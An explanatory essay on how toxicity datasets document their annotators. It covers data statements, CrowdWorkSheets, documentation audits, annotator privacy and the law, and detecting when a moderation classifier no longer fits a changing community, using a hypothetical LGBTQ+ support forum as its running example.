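A conscientious builder can still add information marked "no" in the table, and may answer an item marked "yes" without giving useful information. *AI Data Development* (2025) proposes scoring datasheets, with 1 point for a clearly stated purpose, 0 for a vague one and −1 for none. "To train a classifier that detects toxic comments" would presumably earn 1 point, although it leaves out whose idea of toxicity the labels follow.

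### How data statements grew out of value-sensitive design

Batya Friedman and the linguist Emily Bender began working on data statements after Friedman gave a guest lecture on value-sensitive design in Bender's seminar. As McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman explain in *Data Statements* (2024), they started from an account of bias that Friedman had helped to write in the 1990s. Bias can reflect prejudice that already exists in society, or it can emerge later, when people use a system with a population it was not built for. The support forum has this second problem with the news site's classifier.

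Bender and Friedman tried data statements on two existing datasets, one of tweets and one of video interviews. They also wrote value scenarios, which are stories about how data statements might turn out. In one, the field standardised data statements too quickly and they became a way of excluding people. Bender and Friedman therefore called for tests with a wide range of practitioners before anyone settled the format.

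The test took place online over three days in May 2020. Thirty-eight practitioners from 16 countries brought 29 datasets that ranged from tweets to proverbs, just over half of them in varieties of English. They worked in small groups, where one person drafted a data statement and another interviewed the drafter about the dataset. The interviews worked well enough that the current guide recommends them, preferably with an interviewer from outside the project, who would probably ask which crowdworkers labelled the data if the drafter didn't say.

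The organisers searched the drafts and discussions for places where the original nine sections had confused people or left something out. They added seven sections, including one on limitations, and merged two others, for a total of 15. They then compared the result with datasheets, question by question, and made five more revisions as a result. None were to the section on annotators, which is unsurprising because the datasheet questions cover annotators so little.

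McMillan-Major and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly consulted people who create datasets. They consulted few paid annotators and few people who choose datasets, use the resulting systems or are affected by them. This is a serious gap by the standards of value-sensitive design. Version 2 reflects what dataset creators found hard to write, and nobody yet knew whether readers like the forum's owners could find what they needed in it. Version 3 drew on further work with Deaf and Indigenous language communities and added sections on distribution and maintenance.

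### The questions in CrowdWorkSheets

Díaz and colleagues have six questions about selecting annotators. In shortened form, they are:

1. Should some perspectives count for more, and how did you find them?
2. Would some perspectives be harmful to include, and how did you screen them out?
3. Did you select annotators by sociodemographic characteristics?
4. What overall statistics do you have about the annotators?
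5. Do you have reason to think those characteristics affected the labels?
6. Does the pool include the communities that a model trained on the data may affect?

The news site would have to answer the first question with something like "No, we took whoever was available," and the forum would learn a good deal from that alone. A builder answering the second question has to admit to exclusions that might otherwise pass as quality control. The last question is hard to answer for a dataset that strangers may reuse, but the site could at least answer it for its own readers.

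Díaz and colleagues show how the questions work by answering them for an invented dataset of 20,000 English-language tweets, rated on a four-point toxicity scale. Its creators wanted the judgement of people who had experienced online harassment. They screened for that experience, aimed for a rough gender balance and reserved at least 10% of places for people over 65. They released every response instead of a single combined label.

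Even this careful entry would leave the forum's operators unsure about the annotators' sexual orientation, because the creators' account of selection doesn't mention it. The creators defined experience of harassment broadly enough to include anyone who had moderated an online forum, so a heterosexual moderator of a gardening forum would qualify. The operators would have to look for sexual orientation in the demographic breakdown that comes with the data.

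The entry does show how the quality checks could remove dissent. Each batch of 40 tweets contained five checks, two of which were tweets the researchers had already rated. If an annotator failed two or more checks, the researchers discarded the whole batch. An attentive annotator who disagreed with them about both tweets would therefore lose all 40 answers. The researchers chose tweets they expected no disagreement about, so this may be rare, but readers can judge the rule because the researchers documented it.

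Five more questions deal with release and maintenance. The builder explains whether the labels may change over time, which changes in conditions or definitions would make them less useful, and whether anyone will track or limit how people use the dataset. The builder also states what annotators know about its release and whether they can withdraw their answers.

The invented dataset's creators expect attitudes to change, so they give the month and year when someone wrote each tweet and when annotators rated it. They also publish their instructions and invite other teams to add ratings. New ratings would keep the dataset current, but they could also change whose judgement it contains, because another team may recruit quite different people. McMillan-Major and Bender want every new version of a dataset to have a new version of its data statement, which would deal with this problem if the added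 ratings counted as a new version.

Readers can't tell from dates alone when labels are out of date, so the support forum could name the events that should make people stop trusting the labels, such as a change in its rule on slurs or a large influx of new members.

### A worked entry

Suppose the news site's documentation contains this:

> Comments labelled by crowdworkers and checked for quality. Suitable for content moderation.

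The forum's owners moderate content, so they would reasonably conclude that the dataset suits them. The following version covers the same invented dataset:

| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| Whose judgement we wanted | Adult readers of our site, each counting equally. |
| Whose judgement we got | 1,200 adults in the United States who were available on a crowdwork platform between March and May 2025. We did not ask whether they read our site. |
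| LGBTQ+ annotators | 92 people said they were LGBTQ+ and 180 preferred not to answer. About two-thirds of comments had no label from any of the 92, and they were the majority on about 160 of 40,000 comments. |
| What we asked | "Would this comment make you want to leave the discussion?" Annotators gave their own opinion and did not see the article or the replies. |
| How we combined answers | Majority vote of five. We kept individual answers and will consider requests to use them. |
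| What we don't know | How annotators judge reclaimed slurs or quoted abuse. We did not collect enough examples to tell. |
| Unsuitable uses | Communities whose members use slurs about themselves, unless their members have tested the labels first. |
| When to stop relying on it | If we change our comment rules, or after May 2027 unless we have repeated the labelling on a sample. |

The forum's owners want to represent people who have been members for at least six months. They can see from the second row that the news site recruited nobody on that basis, and from the third that LGBTQ+ annotators had almost no influence on the final labels. The row on what the site doesn't know covers the posts that matter most to them. They could read all this in a couple of minutes, before building anything.

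The owners can't learn from the entry how often members would disagree with the labels, because strangers might, by luck, judge most posts as the members would. To find out, the owners would still need members to label a test set.

A builder who collected much less information could still write something useful. McMillan-Major and Bender advise authors to state plainly when they don't know something. The forum would know not to assume anything if it read "We did not ask annotators about their sexual orientation", whereas a blank could mean that the site had forgotten to fill in the form. Poor records can mean that later users need the data relabelled, as Riabi and colleagues did with all 2,650 of their contractor's French texts.

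### Intended judgement and captured judgement

The first row of the news site's entry records whose judgement the site wanted, which is a choice that needs a reason. The second records whose judgement it captured, which is a matter of fact and depends on who saw the advertisement, passed the screening test and finished the work. The site wanted its readers' judgement, but its labels came from crowdworkers who may never have visited it. The labels may therefore not represent even the site's own readers, let alone the forum's members.

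A builder who records only who they meant to include, and not who took part, can mislead readers without writing anything false. Suppose the forum invites 50 long-standing members to label posts, including ten who left in the past year, and only one of those ten takes part. The owners could truthfully write that they designed the dataset to include people who had left. A reader would then assume that it reflects the views of members who quit because they could not bear the word "dyke", when at most one such person labelled any posts.

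If the documentation records only who labelled the data, readers can't tell whether that mix was intended. "Forty current members and one former member" could describe a deliberate choice or a failure to reach more former members. Someone extending the dataset needs to know which, because they might otherwise repeat proportions that nobody intended.

The owners should therefore date the statement of whom the classifier represents, and not edit it once labelling starts. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend drafting documentation early and revising it often. That works well for facts, but a statement of intent revised after the labels arrive can easily become a description of the people who happened to do the labelling. If the owners change their minds, they can add a second dated statement explaining why.

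A list of annotators does not fully describe whose judgement the labels capture. The news site's pool was nearly 8% LGBTQ+, but the majority vote removed almost all of that group's influence. When annotators apply a written rule, the labels are meant to reflect the judgement of whoever wrote the rule. A useful entry therefore also includes the instructions and the method of combining answers.

### Describing annotators without exposing them

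The details that help a reader judge a dataset can also identify the people who labelled it. Suppose the forum publishes four facts about each of its 50 annotators: one of five age groups, one of three lengths of membership, one of three levels of religious belief and one of six answers about which slurs could be aimed at them. That makes 270 combinations. If annotators were spread evenly across them, the chance that nobody else shared a given annotator's combination would be:

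(269/270)⁴⁹ ≈ 0.83

About 42 of the 50 annotators would have a unique combination of characteristics. Real annotators would cluster in the common combinations, so fewer would be unique, but those who were would mostly come from the smallest groups. Many forum members might recognise a religious trans woman in her sixties, for example.

The main danger is that other members, rather than outsiders, could identify annotators, because they know who volunteered. If a volunteer mentions in a thread that she voted to hide a certain post, anyone with the data could look for her row. Researchers need each annotator's code to stay the same across posts so they can tell strict annotators from lenient ones, but anyone who found her row could use that code to find everything else she labelled.

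McMillan-Major and Bender advise builders to report annotator demographics for the whole dataset, not for each individual, and suggest giving ranges when the group is small. Riabi and colleagues gave age ranges for their two annotators, 25–30 and 40–45, but anyone who knew the research team could probably still identify each one. With only totals, readers learn that 92 annotators were LGBTQ+ but not how those 92 voted, so they can't check whether the group disagreed with everyone else or give its labels more weight.

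The invented dataset in CrowdWorkSheets reflects the opposite choice. Each response was released with its annotator's demographics, grouped broadly enough that no annotator was unique. Yet according to the same entry, the dataset's creators told annotators about steps to prevent anyone from linking responses to sociodemographic information. The release seems to contradict this assurance, and an annotator who relied on it would have good reason to complain.

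Broader categories make it much less likely that an annotator has a unique combination of answers. With two age groups and three answers about slurs, the forum would have six combinations, and an annotator's chance of being unique would fall to about 1 in 7,600 if annotators were evenly spread across them. But broad categories can also hide the difference a reader is looking for. Grouping lesbians and gay men together, for example, would make it impossible to see whether lesbians judge "dyke" differently.

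The forum could publish counts for each group instead of a row for each person. On the posts that all 50 members label, it might report that 9 of 12 lesbians would leave a joke up. Readers could then compare groups without following one person's answers from post to post. This wouldn't work for the training posts, which have only five labels each, because a group would often contain only one person. Even in a larger group, the counts reveal each member's answer if everyone agrees.

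The owners could keep the individual rows and share them only with people who explain what they want to do and agree not to identify anyone. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend publishing the documentation even when the data must stay private, so that others can at least find out what exists. But restricted access depends on someone handling requests, and a small forum may close, leaving no one to do so.

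The law also limits what the forum can collect. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, treats information that reveals someone's sexual orientation, ethnicity or religious beliefs as special category data, which organisations may not process unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection also covers data that reveal sexual orientation indirectly. A record of which slurs could be aimed at an annotator would very likely qualify. On an LGBTQ+ support forum, a list of annotators' names might qualify too.

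Replacing usernames with codes doesn't take the data outside the GDPR while the forum keeps the key linking the two. Destroying the key protects annotators better, but then nobody can find and delete a person's answers if she changes her mind. The invented dataset's creators kept no link between people and responses, so they told annotators beforehand that they could not withdraw later.

A sensible compromise would be for the forum's owners to store the key separately for six months, let annotators withdraw during that time, publish nothing until the six months end, and then destroy the key. They should explain this plan before anyone volunteers.

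### What the law requires builders to document

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring this kind of record, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers of those systems to have suitable practices for collecting and labelling data, and to state what they assume the data measure and represent. The data must also be representative enough for the system's purpose. Annex IV, which lists the technical documentation developers need, mentions datasheets and labelling procedures.

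None of this expressly requires a description of the annotators. A regulator could reasonably ask for one if the labels were matters of opinion, because it is hard to explain what such labels represent without saying whose opinions they are. But a completed datasheet would not prove compliance. Gebru and colleagues followed lawyers' advice and replaced questions that asked directly about regulatory compliance with questions about relevant facts.

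These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

An ordinary comment classifier will probably fall outside the high-risk rules even then, because the listed uses include certain systems for hiring, education, policing, migration and access to essential services, but not the moderation of online comments. However, the purpose matters more than the model, so the news site's classifier would probably count as high-risk if an employer used it to monitor staff messages and evaluate how employees behave. The missing information about annotators could then become a legal problem.

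If the forum instead used a general-purpose language model with a written policy, the model's supplier would have separate duties, including publishing a summary of the content used to train it. The forum could not learn from that summary whose judgement the model's handling of a reclaimed slur reflects.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, hosting services must generally give users a reason when they remove a post, and disclose whether they used automated means to decide. Larger services must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. Accuracy depends on whose labels the service treats as correct, but the Act does not require the service to disclose this. A member whose joke was removed could therefore learn that the decision was automated but not whose judgement the software was trained to reproduce.

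## Whether documentation is written and acted on

The forum's owners could rule out the news site's labels in a couple of minutes because somebody had written a candid entry about the annotators. Most real datasets come with much less documentation. Even with a good entry, the owners might skim it, or read it and use the labels anyway.

### How often builders describe their annotators

*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviews 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse in 36 languages. For 78 of them (58%), the builders reported no annotator demographics at all. They reported age and gender most often, for 33 datasets each. They reported annotators' prior experience of the subject, social media or online abuse for seven datasets, sexual orientation for six and political leanings for three. If the forum's owners searched all 135 datasets for labels by LGBTQ+ people, they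 could not tell from the documentation whether 129 of them had any.

The documentation has gaps beyond demographics. The builders of 23 datasets did not define hate speech, and those of 69 did not clearly describe their quality checks, so a reader couldn't tell whether the checks had screened out dissenting annotators. Builders may have collected some of the missing details without publishing them. For example, they may have asked annotators about their sexuality and withheld the answers to protect them. Wang and colleagues also found the datasets mainly through a community-run catalogue and the first few pages of search results, so their sample is not random.

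In computer vision, dataset builders reported annotators' demographics much less often. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021) analyzed 114 dataset papers, 63 of which involved human annotation. Of those 63, 40 described the annotators in some way, but only five (8%) gave demographics, compared with 42% of the hate speech datasets. Four mentioned pay. The datasets date from 1994 to 2020, with a median of 2011, so most came out before anyone had proposed datasheets. The higher rate for hate speech could be due to the new templates, but researchers who study hate speech also have a more obvious reason to care who labels it.

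Xu and Jurgens list 24 datasets that include individual labels and information about the annotators. The list shows which traits builders choose to record, though not how common such datasets are. Gender or sex is recorded in 22 of the 24, and sexuality or LGBTQ+ identity in five. But Kumar and colleagues found that LGBTQ+ identity made a significant difference to toxicity ratings and gender did not. Three of the five datasets that record sexuality or LGBTQ+ identity contain English text labelled for toxicity or hate speech: the datasets by Kumar and colleagues and by Goyal and colleagues, and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus from 2022. The forum's owners would do well to start with those three.

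The largest audit of datasets in general, *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024), examined all 24,065 datasets that were on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, in March 2023. Only 30.9% had a non-empty dataset card, the platform's documentation page. Those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads, however, so someone choosing a popular dataset would usually find something to read. Of the datasets with cards, 86 of the 100 most downloaded had text in all five sections of the suggested template, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded.

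A completed section may still contain very little. Yang and colleagues checked only for section headings with text below them. The template covers annotators in one part of a section on how the dataset was made, so "labelled by crowdworkers" would probably have counted. In the top 100 cards, the section on social impact, bias and limitations made up 2.1% of the text. (The paper's discussion also gives roughly 2% as the share of cards with this section, but that can't be right, since even among datasets with no downloads, 7.9% of cards had every section.) Five people rated 150 randomly chosen cards, and gave them an average of 2.92 out of 5 for describing the dataset but only 1.14 for explaining how to use it.

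*TEDI*, a newer paper by Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025), reports an audit of 114 datasets that include human voices. The researchers checked each dataset's documentation against 143 questions, such as whether it mentions consent. Only a few had documentation that addressed consent, privacy and harmful content. Builders who collected data directly from people or through crowdsourcing were more likely to address these topics than those who scraped it from the web.

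Hutiri and colleagues distinguish between "yes" and "yes with evidence or justification". The forum's owners would earn a "yes" for writing that they had recruited long-standing members, and the higher mark if they also published the invitation. Even the higher mark would describe only the documentation, so an auditor would still have to judge whether the dataset met any ethical standard.

### Whether readers notice a problem

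Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether a datasheet helps people notice ethical problems. Her 23 participants worked with machine learning or were studying it, and averaged three and a half years' experience. She gave them a brief from a jewellery chain that wanted to detect faces in its shops, and later to recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. She also gave them 171 photographs, selected so that about 71% appeared to show men and about 89% white people.

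Eleven participants, chosen at random, received a datasheet as well. It stated that the photographs came from a heavily male and white source and that the people pictured had not necessarily consented. Participants spent about 25 minutes thinking aloud about whether and how to use the photographs. Boyd then interviewed them, moving gradually towards a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

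| When participants first raised an ethical issue | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, while working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

The difference between 64% and 33% noticing a problem unprompted would matter a lot if it were real, but if the datasheet had no effect, random assignment would produce a gap this large in its favour about 15% of the time. Boyd would have needed about 42 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. She also coded the recordings herself, and could see on the screen who had a datasheet. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, and she notes that race and policing may have been on participants' minds more than usual. That could have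 raised the percentages in both groups.

The gap was much smaller for the problem most like the forum's, a dataset that leaves some people out. Five of the 11 participants with a datasheet raised biased training data unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without one. This is disappointing, because the datasheet stated the imbalance openly.

The recordings show more clearly how a datasheet can help. Four of the seven participants who noticed something unprompted first did so while reading the datasheet. Another participant, who had already called face detection "scary", skimmed the section on restrictions and said "I don't think I care". The participant then reached a question about whether anyone had analysed the effect on the people pictured, saw that the answer was no, and said "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". This supports McMillan-Major and Bender's advice to state plainly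 what a builder does not know or did not do.

People who notice a problem may still not change the design. Participants finished with a plan, and did not have to persuade a manager or pay for new photographs. Two people with the same datasheet reached nearly opposite views about errors. One wanted to know how badly a false match could hurt somebody and whether a person would check it, while the other preferred extra false alarms to missing a thief. A longer datasheet would not have settled this disagreement, because they weighed the harms differently.

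The forum's owners would also find it harder to recognise a problem with the data than Boyd's participants did. Anyone looking through her photographs could see that most of the faces were white and male. A list of comments and labels doesn't show who the annotators were, and even a reader who knows they were crowdworkers has to infer that they would probably misread the forum's jokes. A missing description could therefore do more harm here than in Boyd's task, although her experiment can't show whether supplying one would help more.

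Neither Boyd's experiment nor any of these audits measured whether documentation changes which group a deployed classifier represents. To test this, researchers could give some teams full documentation for several datasets and other teams minimal documentation. Each team would choose a dataset and deploy a classifier for the same community. Members of that community would then label a shared test set, and researchers would compare how closely each classifier matched their labels. Without such results, it is plausible that documentation helps people choose whose judgement to follow, but there is only modest evidence that it helps readers notice problems.

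### What stops teams writing it or using it

In 2022, Amy Heger and colleagues interviewed 14 machine learning practitioners at one large technology company and had them answer questions from a datasheet. The practitioners' existing documentation was largely ad hoc, and they often struggled to work out what someone unfamiliar with the data would need to know. They also did not connect the questions with the ethical concerns behind them. Similarly, a developer at the news site could easily treat "Who labelled the data?" as an administrative question and answer "a crowdwork platform".

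The most useful parts of the documentation are also hard to write. Yang and colleagues cite an internal Hugging Face user study, which found that people had the most difficulty with the limitations section. Dataset builders can copy the number of comments from a file, but they have to think about communities they don't belong to to realise that reclaimed slurs might be a problem.

Incentives probably don't help either. The news site would do the work, while most of the benefit would go to the forum, which pays it nothing. Yang and colleagues trained a model to predict a dataset's downloads from its card, and the prediction fell by 1.85% when they deleted the section on usage. This seems to suggest that documentation attracts users, but it shows only how the model responds to an edited card. Popular datasets may have better cards because more people ask questions about them, or because their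 builders had more money.

Heger's interviewees wanted documentation automated where possible, and language models make that much easier. The models seem most useful for reading documentation. Hutiri and colleagues annotated their datasets by hand and hope their work will help automate extracting such details. A reliable tool of this kind could search hundreds of papers for the few that mention LGBTQ+ annotators, and the forum's owners could check the passages it found.

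Asking a language model to write the documentation is riskier. The model can summarise the instructions, payment records and recruitment advertisement, but if the news site never asked annotators about their sexuality, it has no answers to summarise. A fluent sentence about "a diverse pool of annotators" would then be worse than a blank. The site could have the model fill in only facts that it can link to a record, and list the questions it can't answer. People should still write the reasons for choosing those annotators, because working out those reasons is much of the purpose of documentation, as Gebru and colleagues argued when they opposed automating datasheets.

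Datasheet answers written as ordinary prose take readers time to find and compare, and Boyd's participants could treat the ethical parts as somebody else's job. Her next project used value-sensitive design to develop a digital guide for engineers who have noticed a problem, to help them understand it in more detail and find suitable technical tools. This is a sensible focus because a datasheet can alert the forum's developer to a mismatch without suggesting what to do about it.

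### When documentation takes the place of a decision

A completed document can make an open question look settled. One of Boyd's participants took some comfort from the datasheet's existence, supposing that "some of the concerns about the data use have obviously been aired", although Boyd had attached it to a deliberately skewed sample.

Documentation can also shift responsibility to people who are badly placed to take it. Suppose the news site warns that its labels don't suit communities whose members use slurs about themselves, but still offers its classifier to small forums for free. When members of the support forum have their posts removed, the site can point to the warning. The warning is honest, but it leaves the problem to volunteers who can't afford new labels.

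Another objection is that documentation can hide values behind facts. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* criticises transparency that leaves out the makers' own values, because the omission implies a "view from nowhere", as if the makers had no position. A table of annotators' ages and genders can have this effect if it omits who wrote the definition of toxicity. The Lamarr Institute's *Data Annotation for Computer Vision* points out that the clients who pay for the work impose their own interpretations on annotators. If so, the table may direct attention to the wrong people.

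Defenders can reply that these faults come from incomplete documentation. Wang and colleagues want researchers to examine their own value judgements and record them with the data, which would answer much of the complaint about a view from nowhere. The participant whom the datasheet partly reassured also questioned it closely, and spent more than nine minutes working through the ethical issues, longer than anyone else in the study.

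Defenders also have an example of documentation informing a decision. Pushkarna and colleagues describe a team that had labelled people in 30,000 images with sensitive attributes such as perceived gender and age range. The team wrote a Data Card partly for the company's internal ethics reviewers, who considered the trade-offs of each subgroup in the labels and clarified which uses of the dataset were acceptable. However, the example comes from the people who designed Data Cards, and the company, unlike a small forum, had staff whose job was to ask such questions.

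The defenders are right that the forum would be worse off without the entry, because its owners can't object to a choice they don't know about. But documentation doesn't oblige anyone to act on it, and this part of the objection survives even if every field is complete. The owners can meet it by writing down what they decided after reading the entry:

> We read the news site's entry on 4 March. Its annotators were not our members, and very few were LGBTQ+. We will not let its classifier hide posts. It may sort the moderators' queue until the end of June. After that, we will switch it off unless members' own labels show that it works here. The forum's two owners made this decision. You can send objections to us.

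The note commits the owners to something members can check. If the classifier is still sorting the queue in August, a member can ask to see the labels that justified keeping it.

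## Detecting that a classifier no longer fits its stakeholders

Suppose the news site's classifier passes the members' test and the forum keeps it after June. In July a larger LGBTQ+ forum closes and 3,000 of its users join, most of them about ten years younger than the existing members. The classifier and its documentation are the same, but the owners tested it against the judgement of a membership that has since changed.

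### Two assumptions about collecting labels again

Gordon and colleagues object that specifying the represented group when collecting a dataset is enough only if builders can afford a new dataset whenever their stakeholders change, and know when that has happened. They think builders rarely have the money. They argue that even builders who do often don't know they need new data, because nobody can tell whether stakeholders disagree with a classifier without modelling the opinions of every annotator or group.

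They are mostly right about money. The news site's dataset has 40,000 comments with five labels each, for a total of 200,000 labels. If each label takes 15 seconds and annotators earn $15 an hour, a new set of the same size would cost about $12,500 in pay alone. The site could afford that every few years, though it has little reason to do it for the forum's benefit. If the forum did the labeling itself, it would need about 833 hours of work, or nearly 17 hours from each of 50 volunteers.

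But noticing a problem takes far fewer labels than training a new classifier. Labels can also cost very little. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) collected an average of 38 a day for more than a year without paying anyone, because volunteers wanted to see how their answers compared with other people's. So even if a small forum can't afford a new dataset to rebuild its classifier, that is a poor reason not to check the classifier it has.

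The claim about modelling every annotator is too strong, since the forum can ask its current members. Modelling the original annotators can show that a classifier overrules people already in the dataset, but it can't reveal everything that happens later. If July's newcomers resemble nobody in the dataset, or if an annotator has since changed her mind, the model will keep predicting the old answers.

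Gordon and colleagues are still right that builders often don't notice when a classifier no longer fits its stakeholders. Teams usually test a classifier on comments they held back from training, with labels from the same annotators. The score can't fall when the users change, because the comments and labels stay the same. Complaints aren't a reliable guide either. A member may not know that software hid her post, and someone who leaves because of abuse may never write to the owners. A drop in complaints may therefore mean that the classifier has improved or that the unhappiest people have left.

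### Five kinds of change

*Bias in Computer Systems*, a 1996 paper by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, gave the account of bias that later shaped data statements. It describes "emergent bias", which can appear because society has learned something that the design doesn't take into account, or because users' knowledge or values differ from what the designers assumed. A careful team can therefore release a classifier that suits its users but no longer suits them a few years later, even if nobody has changed it.

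The original documentation helps most when a classifier moves to a new community. The forum's owners could see from the news site's entry that the annotators were not forum members. They only had to compare two groups, and they knew when the classifier moved because they moved it themselves.

Knowing who labelled the data helps less when the mix of users shifts, as it did in July, because the owners also need to know who belongs to the forum now. Suppose that 20% of long-standing members and 70% of newcomers would hide a joke in which a lesbian calls herself a dyke. If newcomers make up 65% of the represented group, a narrow majority will want to hide the joke, even though no member has changed her mind. The owners chose to represent people who have belonged for at least six months, so the shift would not affect the represented group until January, long after anyone was thinking about the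 new arrivals.

The same people can also change their views. The owners can learn little about this from the documentation except the date of the labels and any events the builder listed as reasons to stop relying on them. CrowdWorkSheets includes a question about such events. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at TU Delft, pointed out in *Design for value change* (2018) that work on value-sensitive design had paid little attention to values changing while people adopt and use a technology. New values can appear, and old ones can gain or lose importance. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* gives social media as an example. After the rise of fake news and political polarisation, truth and the prevention of harm became new considerations in deciding which messages to allow.

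Stakeholders' values can change without making the labels wrong. After a wave of attacks, members might still agree about which posts are abusive but give much more weight to the harm that missed posts do to their targets. The forum should then hide posts at a lower probability of harm. Van de Poel proposes technical features for dealing with value change, and associates them with adaptability, flexibility and robustness. A threshold that the forum's owners can move is a very simple example of such a feature.

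A rule change is the easiest to detect, at least for whoever makes it. In January 2025 Meta rewrote its hateful-conduct policy and began allowing users to claim that people are mentally ill because they are gay or transgender. If an annotator had correctly labeled such a post a violation in 2024, that label would be wrong under the new policy, even if her opinion of the post had not changed. Hartmann and colleagues describe a wider loosening of content rules by platforms since 2024.

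If the documentation includes the rule that annotators applied, anyone can compare it with the current rule. A small site that trained on another company's moderation decisions would have to notice for itself when that company changed its policy, then decide whether to follow the change, because a newer rule isn't necessarily better. Labels that record annotators' own opinions don't become wrong when a rule changes, although they may no longer be what the platform wants.

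Documentation is least useful when the classifier affects a group that nobody recorded. Suppose some refugees join the forum and use translation software to post in English. The software sometimes turns an ordinary word in their language into a slur, and the classifier hides the post. The news site asked annotators about their sexuality but not about translation, so its tables of results could not show the problem. Santy and colleagues give the related example of "presstitute", a term of abuse for journalists in India. A researcher who starts from American comments may well build a classifier that misses it.

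### Changes in language and changes in judgement

A classifier can start making more mistakes because people write differently or because they judge the same words differently. The forum needs new posts in the first case and new labels on the old posts in the second. Most research on classifiers that get worse over time is about changes in language or doesn't separate the two causes.

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on English-language Reddit posts from a Singapore dataset, written between 2017 and 2022, and calculated F1 scores for each year. On hateful posts, the score for GPT-4o, the best model overall, fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Most models got worse at detecting hateful posts and better at recognising harmless ones. The researchers suggest that models rely too much on older meanings, such as reading "gammon" as ham rather than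 as the newer British political insult.

Much of GPT-4o's decline has a duller explanation. F1 on hateful posts depends on how common they are, and they became rarer in this sample. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, scored zero on hateful posts every year, apparently because it called everything harmless. If a share *s* of posts is harmless, a model that always answers "harmless" has an F1 on harmless posts of:

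*F*₁ = 2*s* / (1 + *s*)

The small model scored 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022, so hateful posts must have fallen from about half of the sample to about 29%. GPT-4o's 2017 scores imply that it caught 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 30% of harmless ones. If those rates had stayed the same, the smaller share of hateful posts would have lowered its F1 on them to about 0.63. Changes in language or judgement would have to explain only the remaining drop to 0.60.

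Di Bonaventura and colleagues do not try to separate changes in language from changes in what people find offensive. Their sample probably couldn't have shown the latter, because the dataset came out in 2023 and its makers presumably had all six years of posts labelled at about the same time. The labels would then reflect the judgement of a single period.

A second experiment better isolates the effect of language. Di Bonaventura and colleagues used 341 pairs of sentences in which the second sentence replaces a word with a recently coined one but keeps the same meaning, so the correct label should stay the same. GPT-4o changed its answer on 9.4% of the pairs and Perspective on 2.9%. Six of the 20 models changed theirs on more than 10%.

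The researchers also conclude that standard static benchmarks are unreliable guides to performance as language evolves. They compared how the 20 models ranked on four such benchmarks with how they ranked in these two experiments. Seven of the eight correlations were negative, but all eight 90% confidence intervals included zero. The benchmarks correlated with each other at an average of 0.36, and an interval calculated the same way for that figure would also include zero. With so few models, these results are weak evidence for or against the researchers' conclusion.

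Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, looked for words that have gained a derogatory meaning and kept an ordinary one. They began with more than 20,000 terms and compared American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 with online posts from 2001 to 2024. They found 19 such words, including "snowflake", "ratchet" and "curry". A classifier that treats every use of "snowflake" the same way will either hide posts about the weather or miss the insult.

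The list is useful for testing a classifier on both meanings of a word, but it doesn't show how many words have changed meaning. Language models did much of the selection, judging words first in the role of an early twentieth-century linguist and then of a modern one. Separate runs of the same model agreed on only about 20% of the words. All 19 words moved from neutral to derogatory. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, because old newspapers rarely printed abuse. The list therefore has no examples of reclamation, the change that matters most to the forum.

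Neither study shows people changing their minds about a post. Researchers could test for this directly by showing the same posts to the same annotators a year or two later. Evidence of this kind appears to be scarce, so it is hard to say how long a set of toxicity labels stays valid.

Anyone who tries it will have to allow for ordinary inconsistency. If 33% of members' answers to closely divided posts changed over two years, most of those changes could be noise, given that Jigsaw's annotators contradicted themselves on 29% of such comments. The forum's owners could compare the two-year figure with how often members change their answers within a few days. They should also check whether one answer has become more common, as it would after a real change of view, because careless answers tend to cancel out.

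### Measuring whom a classifier agrees with

Even perfect records of who labelled the data don't settle whose judgement a classifier reproduces. Cambo and Gergle (2022), in *Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity*, cite earlier work in which some models trained only on women's labels matched men's labels more closely than women's. One possible reason is that an algorithm can more easily learn to react to particular words than to work out what a comment implies. Cambo and Gergle use "model positionality" to mean a model's social and cultural position relative to the people who build it, label its data and use it. To find that position, a builder has to compare the model's outputs with people's answers.

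Santy and colleagues did this for demographic groups. They put 300 posts from Dynahate, a hate speech dataset, on LabintheWild, a website where volunteers take part in studies to learn about themselves. 484 people gave 5,005 ratings, about 17 per post, and answered questions about their background. (The full study, which also asked whether everyday actions are socially acceptable, had 1,096 participants from 87 countries.) For each group, the researchers averaged the ratings of each post and correlated those averages with each system's output. The systems included Perspective, GPT-4 and Rewire, a commercial hate speech classifier.

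| Participants | Perspective | Rewire | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Other first language | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| White | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Black | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Asian | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Latino | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.31 |

Rewire agreed much more with native English speakers than with other people, while Perspective agreed almost equally with both groups. Among ethnic groups, white participants had the lowest correlation with Perspective, which the researchers had not expected. A site that replaced Perspective with Rewire would therefore change whose judgement it followed, even if nobody intended it.

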